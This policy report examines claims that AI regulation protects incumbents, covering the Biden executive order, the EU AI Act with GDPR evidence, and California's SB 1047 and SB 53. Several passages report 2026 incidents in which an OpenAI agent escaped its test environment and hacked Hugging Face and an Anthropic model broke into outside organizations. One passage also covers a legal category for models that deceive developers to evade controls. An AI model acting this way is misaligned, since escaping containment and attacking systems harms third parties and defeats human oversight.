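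In March 2025, Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, gave the fullest reply from a former official. On the Ezra Klein podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, he listened to a recording of Andreessen's account and said he had met Andreessen once. Klein asked whether the account matched that conversation. Buchanan answered that Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competition. He then defended the administration's record, but did not say whether anyone had spoken the words Andreessen attributed to officials. The two men may not have been describing the same meeting.

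Buchanan conceded that the rising scale of AI models pushes the industry toward big companies, though he said the administration had been pushing the other way. He also cited a July 2024 government report that found the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models. The report came out within weeks of the May meetings, and a plan to stop people from releasing models on the internet would have contradicted it.

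Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been among those chosen, also denied the story. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he told Weiss, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had attended meetings with the administration and other AI companies, but nobody had proposed such an arrangement. Altman had an obvious reason to deny it, and he could speak only about the meetings he attended.

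No memo, draft order or minutes describing the alleged plan have become public. The public documents suggest that the administration wanted competition. In the 2023 order, Biden promised a "fair, open, and competitive ecosystem" in which small developers could keep innovating, and he named the risk that dominant companies would use their control of chips, computing power and data against rivals. He repeated the goal in another order, published in the Federal Register (2025) that January. The 2023 order is the better evidence because Biden signed it before Andreessen had accused anyone. Still, governments often promise competition while doing things that reduce it, and a public promise cannot show what an official said in private.

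An official probably spoke bluntly about restricting AI and about the poor prospects of startups, but the evidence does not establish that the White House had adopted a plan for a cartel. Andreessen had argued in his 2023 essay that regulation would protect the largest companies, so he may have mistaken one official's opinion, or a forecast about costs, for settled policy. Notes from the meetings could resolve the question.

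### From a private meeting to public policy

Andreessen and Horowitz had turned their complaints into a political program before most people heard about the meetings. They called it the "Little Tech Agenda", meaning policies that favor startups over the largest companies. In July 2024 they cited it as their reason for backing Trump. Besides AI, they were concerned about a proposed tax on unrealized investment gains, which Andreessen said would end venture capital: "Firms like ours just don't exist" (Fortune, 2024). *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a post on the blog Techdirt, questioned the name because Andreessen had sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies.

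Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, says Andreessen and his allies had urged him to do it. Andreessen had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate. But Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, months before the Rogan and Weiss interviews, so the cartel story probably strengthened a decision the party had already made.

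Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument at an international AI summit in Paris. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and suggested that companies asking for safety rules might be trying to crush future competitors. Altman's 2023 request for licensing is a real example of an incumbent asking for regulation. Order 14110 is a poor example if Buchanan is right about its origins, because he said that the leading laboratories did not know the reporting duty was coming and that not all of them were pleased with it.

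The influence of a16z deserves the same scrutiny as that of companies asking for rules. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that senior White House officials regularly called the firm before anyone else outside government when they considered AI policy. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI until the end of June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. This access doesn't prove that the firm got policies it wouldn't have got otherwise.

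The cartel claim continued to circulate after the order was revoked. In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied "True" to a clip of the Weiss interview and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. Where officials worked afterwards is weak evidence of what they told two investors in 2024.

When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development that September, the conservative outlet PJ Media presented Andreessen's account as an earlier version of the same scheme. The column quotes Andreessen's claim that officials would wrap the chosen companies in a "government cocoon", and his warning that he was paraphrasing. Even an exact quotation from a Biden official would not show what Amodei wanted two years later.

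### How the order answers the four questions

The order gave officials information and some discretion over who had to supply it. The Secretary of Commerce could change the reporting thresholds, and the order called for regular updates to them. It also commissioned a report on models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, with recommendations for "regulating or overseeing" their training, publication and use. A critic could reasonably see the beginnings of stronger control in that request, although the recommendations would have bound nobody until the government took further action.

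The burden fell mainly on the largest developers. Buchanan said that the duty to share test results really applied only to "the top couple labs". The reporting rules had no exemption based on revenue, but a startup that trained small models or built products on someone else's did not have to report. A mid-sized challenger would have had to report once it planned a training run above 10^26 operations, and by then the paperwork would have cost far less than the training. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, so it might have reached a university laboratory or a small biotechnology company.

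The main evidence about who wanted the rule comes from Buchanan, a former official with a reason to deny regulatory capture. He said that the leading companies had first promised voluntarily to test their models, and that the administration then required them to share the results. Companies that already ran such tests would have found the rule fairly easy to comply with, which gave them some advantage over a newcomer. But that is much less than the protection from competition that Andreessen described. By early 2025 he counted at least six companies with world-class models, whereas in late 2022 OpenAI had seemed to be pulling far ahead of its competitors.

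The power ended less than 15 months after Biden signed the order, which counts against the ratchet. Critics had objected that Biden acted without Congress, but that also let Trump end the reporting duties with a signature. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute survived and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, much as Higgs would have expected of an agency that had lost its original purpose. Trump's June 2026 order also took up some similar tasks, though the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes that order's oversight of models as voluntary.

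## The EU AI Act and the evidence from European privacy law

The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more power over AI developers than Biden's order did, and no president can revoke it alone. The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it governs particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one part covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that part through its AI Office. Nobody has yet measured the Act's effect on competition. The closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that began to apply in May 2018.

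### What model developers must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document certain information for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rough test for a general-purpose model is that its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and that it can generate language, images or video.

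The Act applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order, because it presumes that they carry "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. It must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

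The Act gives officials considerable discretion over who belongs in this tier. The Commission can add a model below the threshold based on its abilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold itself. Developers must address risks ranging from chemical, biological and nuclear incidents to harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The last two leave officials the most room for judgment.

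Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models that carry systemic risk. The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, but the Act doesn't exempt model developers for having low revenue.

Companies already in the market got extra time to publish summaries of their training data. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the deadline is August 2, 2027 for models released before August 2, 2025, while a newcomer's first model needs a summary from the start. The advantage is probably small, because developers replace their models often.

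Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, but not Meta.

### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. The Act doesn't require approval before release, but an official who can order a model off the market afterwards has much of the power a licensing agency would have.

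Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm. The fixed amount is higher for companies with turnover below €500 million, so a company with €50 million in turnover risks up to 30 percent of it, while one with €20 billion risks up to 3 percent. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce them. A small company would therefore be unlikely to pay the maximum, though the possibility may still worry its investors.

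The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, described the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty had received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported her figures and her confirmation that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

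The AI Office faced a harder case after two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organizations. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, wrote Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

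By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI but might wait until January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers told Euronews that its research exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the Act leaves out one of the most dangerous periods in a model's life cycle, and officials have less power than their critics and supporters assume.

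The office also has few people for the job. Before the powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. An open letter summarized by Uuk warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those declarations. Without enough experts of its own, the office may have to rely on the companies it regulates, a danger described in *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article on technology law. Hiring more specialists would reduce that dependence but would also enlarge the bureaucracy that critics fear.

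### What the Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. It did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models.

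The Omnibus gave companies more time, but it also added rules. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It also moved supervision of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines from national authorities to the central AI Office, as the Commission had proposed.

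### Who lobbied for what

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers began to add them in 2022, and that September OpenAI sent officials a white paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. Perrigo (2023) revealed the white paper in the Time article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave model developers a shorter list of duties instead of classing their models as high-risk. This was roughly what OpenAI had wanted, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's paper mattered.

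OpenAI's position in Brussels does not fit easily with its position in Washington. In May 2023, Altman asked senators to create a licensing agency. The same month, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

The strongest resistance came that November from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which proposed to regulate applications of AI and let the developers of the underlying models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had helped found Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. In December, negotiators rejected self-regulation and agreed on the two tiers. In February 2024 Mistral, which its supporters had presented as Europe's independent alternative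 to the large American companies, announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Virkkunen said she opposed delaying the Act, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. A year later the Omnibus gave companies much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems but none for models.

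OpenAI and Mistral both wanted weaker rules for models. Under the classic theory of capture, OpenAI, as the leading company, should have wanted strict rules, and Mistral, as the challenger, should have fought them. Their shared position counts against the idea that incumbents designed the Act to keep rivals out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper that opposes a central AI regulator, grants that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It adds that they have often turned existing rules to their advantage, and that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, might also try to capture a regulator.

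The companies' shared position was still self-interested. If the law regulates how a model is used but not the model itself, the customer pays for compliance, and many customers are small firms. Small companies therefore don't all have the same interest in AI regulation. A small model developer gains from weak model rules, while a small software company that builds on someone else's model may want its supplier to do the testing. In July 2026 the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained of Europe's "silence" after the Hugging Face attack. Firms that saw the Act mainly as a threat probably would not have made that complaint.

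### Capture by weakening the law

The lobbying over the Act better fits a different account of capture, in which companies gain by keeping the law weak, slow or full of exceptions. Two studies have looked for this kind of capture in AI policy.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts brought up agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. On the EU, interviewees described attempts to widen the open-source exemption and to raise the compute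 threshold so that it would cover fewer models.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had no market position to defend. That argument has weakened since 2024. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer described something closer to the classic theory, in which a large company tries to turn its existing practices into law, so that complying adds little to its costs while its rivals have to catch up. The code of practice could work this way for companies that already ran extensive safety tests.

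The interviews show what a small group of experts believed, but they can't establish how often capture occurs. The researchers chose the experts partly for convenience, and most of the conversations were about American policy before any government had begun to enforce rules on general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think US policy had been captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had.

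Birhane and colleagues counted cases instead. They drew 25 of their 100 news articles at random from a collection that experts had put together, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage in the periods around the four events they studied. Two researchers read each article separately and marked which of the 27 patterns of capture it contained. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, some of the same patterns for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final total of 249 cases.

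The researchers also recorded the arguments that accompanied these cases, and found at least one in 49 of the articles.

| Argument against regulation | Share of the 100 articles |
|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% |
| Rules are needless red tape | 15% |
| Rules harm economic competitiveness | 12% |
| Rules are unclear or inconsistent | 7% |

Appeals to the national interest, such as the need to win an "AI race", ranked third, between red tape and competitiveness.

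Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection and 3 percent of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues had built the collection around articles about regulation and capture, so the Reuters figure better reflects ordinary news coverage. It doesn't show how much lobbying took place, since most lobbying happens in private. The researchers acknowledge that relying on one outlet may bias the sample.

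Their method also cannot distinguish bad arguments from good ones. A minister who says a rule would stifle innovation may be repeating a lobbyist's line, or may be right. None of the 27 patterns specifically describes a company seeking strict rules to burden its rivals, though the researchers could have recorded such a case as lobbying. The study is therefore good evidence that arguments against regulation are common around major AI negotiations, but it can't show which kind of capture is more common.

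### What the GDPR did to small firms

The GDPR is a useful test of whether a rule can help large companies even if nobody designed it to. It is a broad European technology law with heavy fines, and economists could study markets before and after it took effect.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, audience measurement and similar services before and after the GDPR began to apply. One week afterwards, the sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the relative concentration of the vendor market rose by 17 percent.

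The measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares. If three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, the sum is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the smallest vendor leaves the market and the others divide its share in proportion to their size, they have 62.5 and 37.5 percent, and the sum rises to about 5,300. Most of the increase Johnson and colleagues found came from vendors that use personal data and from the growing shares of Google and Facebook.

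By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and the overall market concentration had both returned to about their earlier levels, although the change persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites may have become less cautious when regulators did not impose large fines. The study measures how many sites used a vendor, not how much the vendor earned, and it can't fully separate the law's effect from that of other changes Google or the websites made at the same time.

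Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger losses. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using an economic model to compare the market with and without the GDPR, they estimated that the law cut app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

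Many of the apps that left had few users, so the fall in new apps matters more. Developers seldom know in advance which app will succeed, so if half as many people try, some of the missing apps would have been popular. But the store served the whole world, which left no similar market outside the law's reach for a clean comparison, and Google changed its rules for apps during the same years. The long-run estimate also depends on the assumptions in the economic model and leaves out the value of better privacy. Fewer apps do not necessarily mean more power for the largest companies, and the study did not set out to measure that power.

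### How far the comparison goes

The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles the personal data of people in the EU, including a solo app developer. The AI Act's systemic-risk tier seems to cover about ten companies, judging by how many received the safety questions. Most of them could easily absorb a fixed cost that would ruin a one-person business.

A training run can reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations for far less than a billion dollars. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold would take about 7 million hours of chip time and cost about $14 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. A fixed compliance cost would therefore weigh more heavily on mid-sized challengers than on the largest developers. If complying with the Act cost $1 million per model, it would add about 7 percent to the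 cost of this run but only 0.1 percent to that of a billion-dollar run.

Customers could also be cautious under the AI Act. Websites probably dropped small vendors partly because a site could be liable for what its vendors did with personal data, and Google seemed safer than an unknown company. A bank or hospital choosing an AI model might prefer a developer with a large legal department for the same reason.

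The GDPR findings apply most directly to the AI Act's high-risk rules, which the EU postponed. Like the GDPR, these rules will cover many ordinary businesses, including small software companies. Economists won't be able to study their effect until after December 2027. The duties for all general-purpose models are an intermediate case, because they cover small developers but are much lighter than the duties in the systemic-risk tier.

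### Control, cost, support and duration

The Act supports the claim of a power grab by the state more than Biden's order did. Officials can decide that a model carries systemic risk, judge whether its developer has done enough about that risk, and take the model off the market. They cannot hold up a release by ignoring an application, and companies can challenge them in court if they exceed their powers under the Act. In the first four months, the Commission asked questions and made no known attempt to remove a model. That is too short a time to tell how it will act when a company refuses to cooperate.

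The evidence for the claim about the market is weaker. The largest developers carry the heaviest duties, but a challenger such as Mistral must meet the same ones once it trains a large enough model, and it has far less revenue to pay for them. The GDPR studies make some harm to smaller firms plausible, especially under the high-risk rules, but they don't suggest that the model rules will have an effect of similar size.

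The lobbying record is the evidence that most weakens the critics' case. Leading companies tried to soften the rules for AI models, and the campaign to enforce them has come largely from researchers and civil-society groups. Most of the major developers later signed the code of practice, but by then the duties were already law, and signing was a convenient way to meet them.

The record on duration is mixed. Lawmakers postponed the broadest duties before they took effect, which few people would expect from a simple ratchet, but the AI Office gained staff and new areas to supervise, and the EU added two prohibitions. The reason for supervising advanced models became stronger in the summer of 2026, so the office's growth is not yet an example of Higgs's ratchet.

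## California's two frontier AI bills

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both of the frontier AI bills that the California legislature passed in 2024 and 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Both used the same compute threshold, but SB 1047 would have let the state sue the developer of an unsafe model. In SB 53, legislators gave up that power for a narrower rule that mainly requires developers to publish what they do about safety.

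### What each bill required

The left column below follows the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and the right column follows the signed text of its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Those whose model took more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
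| Further training of an existing model | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations, if it cost over $10 million | Counts toward the 10^26 total |
| Before training | Security measures and a written safety protocol | No duty tied to the start of training |
| Shutdown | Ability to halt training and every copy the developer controls | None |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published transparency report |
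| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | All employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
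| New state body | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |

SB 1047 would have applied before a developer had anything to sell. The developer's safety protocol would have had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. "Critical harm" included weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks on infrastructure that do at least $500 million in damage. The definition also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, so the attorney general and the courts would have had to decide what else qualified.

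Developers would not have needed official approval before releasing a model, but the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release, a slower version of the European Commission's power to take a model off the market. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how the developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Because the leading laboratories write the most elaborate protocols, a newcomer might have had to match them to feel safe from a lawsuit.

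Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The state can fine a developer for breaking its framework, but because the developer writes that framework itself, it has a reason to promise little.

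SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53 does. If a model's training computation cost $200 million, a first violation that caused harm could have brought a civil penalty of $20 million, and a later one $60 million, in addition to any damages. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face it. Its fines apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

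The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the definition of an incident matters. It would probably have qualified under SB 1047, which covered any case in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Most of SB 53's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage). The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly have argued that the attack fit none of SB 53's categories.

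### How SB 1047 lost powers before the veto

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 already provided for a new state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). Wiener called it the Frontier Model Division. Developers would have had to certify to the Division, under penalty of perjury, that they complied with the law. In June, Wiener narrowed the bill to very large models and changed the shutdown rules to address objections from open-source developers, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*.

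Wiener made the largest cuts on August 15. Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill. Wiener dropped the Division and the perjury penalty, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could change that figure.

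He also added requirements that developers publish their protocols and audit reports, with sensitive details removed, and that an existing state agency write binding rules for auditors. The planned oversight board grew from five members to nine.

Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic had written in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. He adopted several of the company's suggestions, according to Fortune (2024), and Anthropic became more supportive. This is clear evidence that a leading developer influenced the text, but the changes reduced the state's powers and created no obvious barrier to competitors. This could have been regulatory capture that weakened the law, or good advice from people who knew the technology.

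SB 1047's requirement that training cost more than $100 million would have helped keep smaller companies outside the bill as computing got cheaper. At the chip prices used earlier for the EU threshold, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, so the bill would have covered it. If the price of computing fell by half, the same run would cost $70 million and the bill would no longer apply, although a compute threshold alone would still have covered it.

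The same cost requirement could also exempt powerful models. *Radical Optionality* points out that the Chinese startup DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model of its R1 system, which matched leading models when it appeared in January 2025. An earlier version of SB 1047 had no cost test and let an agency update the definition of a covered model. The final bill fixed the cost threshold in the statute, which kept officials from changing it but also meant that it might soon be outdated.

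Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also thought the bill too strict on large systems doing basic tasks. But he rejected the view that government should wait for harm before acting, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", so his veto did not endorse the general case against pre-emptive bills.

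A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold he had criticized. He may have accepted it because a badly placed threshold does less damage when it triggers a report than when it triggers a ban. SB 53 also drew on a June 2025 report by experts Newsom had convened after the veto, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

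### Who supported and opposed the bills

SB 1047 divided the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) lists the Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk and Anthropic among the bill's supporters, and OpenAI, Meta and Democratic leaders in Congress among its opponents. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* adds Google and a16z to the critics, and Fortune reported that the startup incubator Y Combinator also had lobbyists working on the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), written for a coalition of business groups, said no amendment could fix the bill's flaws and asked for a national approach.

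Some opponents of the bill had no market lead to protect. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported that Hugging Face, the nonprofit software developer Mozilla and the open research group EleutherAI told Wiener the bill's definitions were vague and its compute thresholds would become obsolete. OpenAI said it opposed the bill because the federal government should regulate AI safety.

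The blog post *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* asked whether OpenAI would support a federal law identical to SB 1047. It also challenged critics to withdraw their claim that SB 1047 would give OpenAI and other large companies a permanent monopoly, now that OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI's opposition makes that claim hard to believe, at least as an account of what the company wanted. But a law can protect companies that fought it, as the GDPR may have protected Google for a few months. There were also incumbents on both sides, since Musk and Anthropic had frontier models of their own.

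SB 53 met less resistance. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Other supporters included the state labor federation, the University of California and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The registered opponents were business associations, including the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. No frontier developer appears on either list, although Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill that September. Large companies can leave opposition to their trade associations, so their absence doesn't prove they had no objections.

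### An agency with only paperwork to receive

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the most careful argument that even a modest AI regulator would grow. His 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, assumes that AI will eventually threaten the income of powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups can put pressure on regulators.

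Ball asks the reader to imagine working at the Frontier Model Division, where the job is to receive and file safety certifications. If someone used AI to attack a water plant, the FBI would take over the case. Without such attacks, the employee would have almost nothing to do but would still have a budget to justify. Ball argues that this creates an incentive to find risks to police, whether or not they are serious.

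He then supposes that parents begin teaching their children at home with AI and public schools lose pupils. Teachers' unions and legislators want to know whether the models are biased or follow the state curriculum. The Division has no authority over these questions, but it employs the state's experts on frontier models. An official might reread a developer's certification, decide that the company can't guarantee safety, and demand its internal records or encourage a lawsuit. Legislators who approve of the result could then give the Division more staff and wider powers.

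Nobody in this story has to be corrupt or break the law, and the agency grows without the kind of crisis that Higgs's theory requires. But the outcome of every step has to favor the agency, including the lawsuit and the vote to expand its powers. Ball offered the story as a hypothetical and did not show how often small regulators grow this way.

Part of Ball's argument concerned a version of SB 1047 that Wiener soon changed. Ball warned that the Division could lower the threshold for fine-tuned models until it covered almost any model for schools or law firms. The fixed $10 million minimum prevented this. SB 53 has no Division. AI incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles fires and earthquakes and so doesn't depend on AI for its work. Supporters had described a draft that let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but under the signed law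 the Department of Technology recommends changes and the legislature decides.

The department must make those recommendations every year from 2027. A yearly review can help remove outdated rules, but it also gives anyone who wants a broader law a regular occasion to ask for one. The legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Critics can read this as a plan to expand the law, while defenders can read it as a promise to wait for evidence before expanding it.

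A reader who shared Ball's worries replied in a comment on his essay with an argument defenders often make, that a minimal law now might prevent a broader one passed in a panic. That depends on whether the minimal law would satisfy the demand for a broader one.

### Ways to keep an early rule narrow

A transparency rule limits officials most directly, but like Biden's order, it lets a developer release a model despite alarming test results. SB 53 narrows this gap slightly, since a company whose framework rules out such a release would be breaking its own commitment.

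An exemption for small firms limits the harm to competition. SB 53 sets two levels of duties, divided by a revenue threshold. Frontier developers below the threshold must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. Only developers above it must also have a framework and publish risk assessments. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, so an owner can't avoid the heavier duties by splitting the business. Dario Amodei has since made a similar argument for revenue thresholds.

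A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, which makes it the most direct answer to the ratchet. But renewal can become a formality, and companies may put off expensive safety work if they expect the duty to expire. The main duties in SB 53 have no end date, though the law does dissolve the group planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, once the group has delivered its report.

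Legislators can also make a duty depend on what a model has been shown to do. A law might require military-grade security only after tests find that a model gives expert help in making a biological weapon. This would answer Newsom's objection to judging models by size. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that such a rule gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A law could require every developer above a certain size to run the tests, but that would bring back the size threshold.

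Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock combine several of these measures in *Radical Optionality*, their April 2026 essay on building the capacity to regulate before adopting strict rules. Their proposals include reporting and transparency duties, whistleblower protections, secure information sharing between agencies and allies, and government testing of models. They consider SB 53's whistleblower protection too limited because it covers only employees who work on catastrophic risks, and they want a federal law that protects more people.

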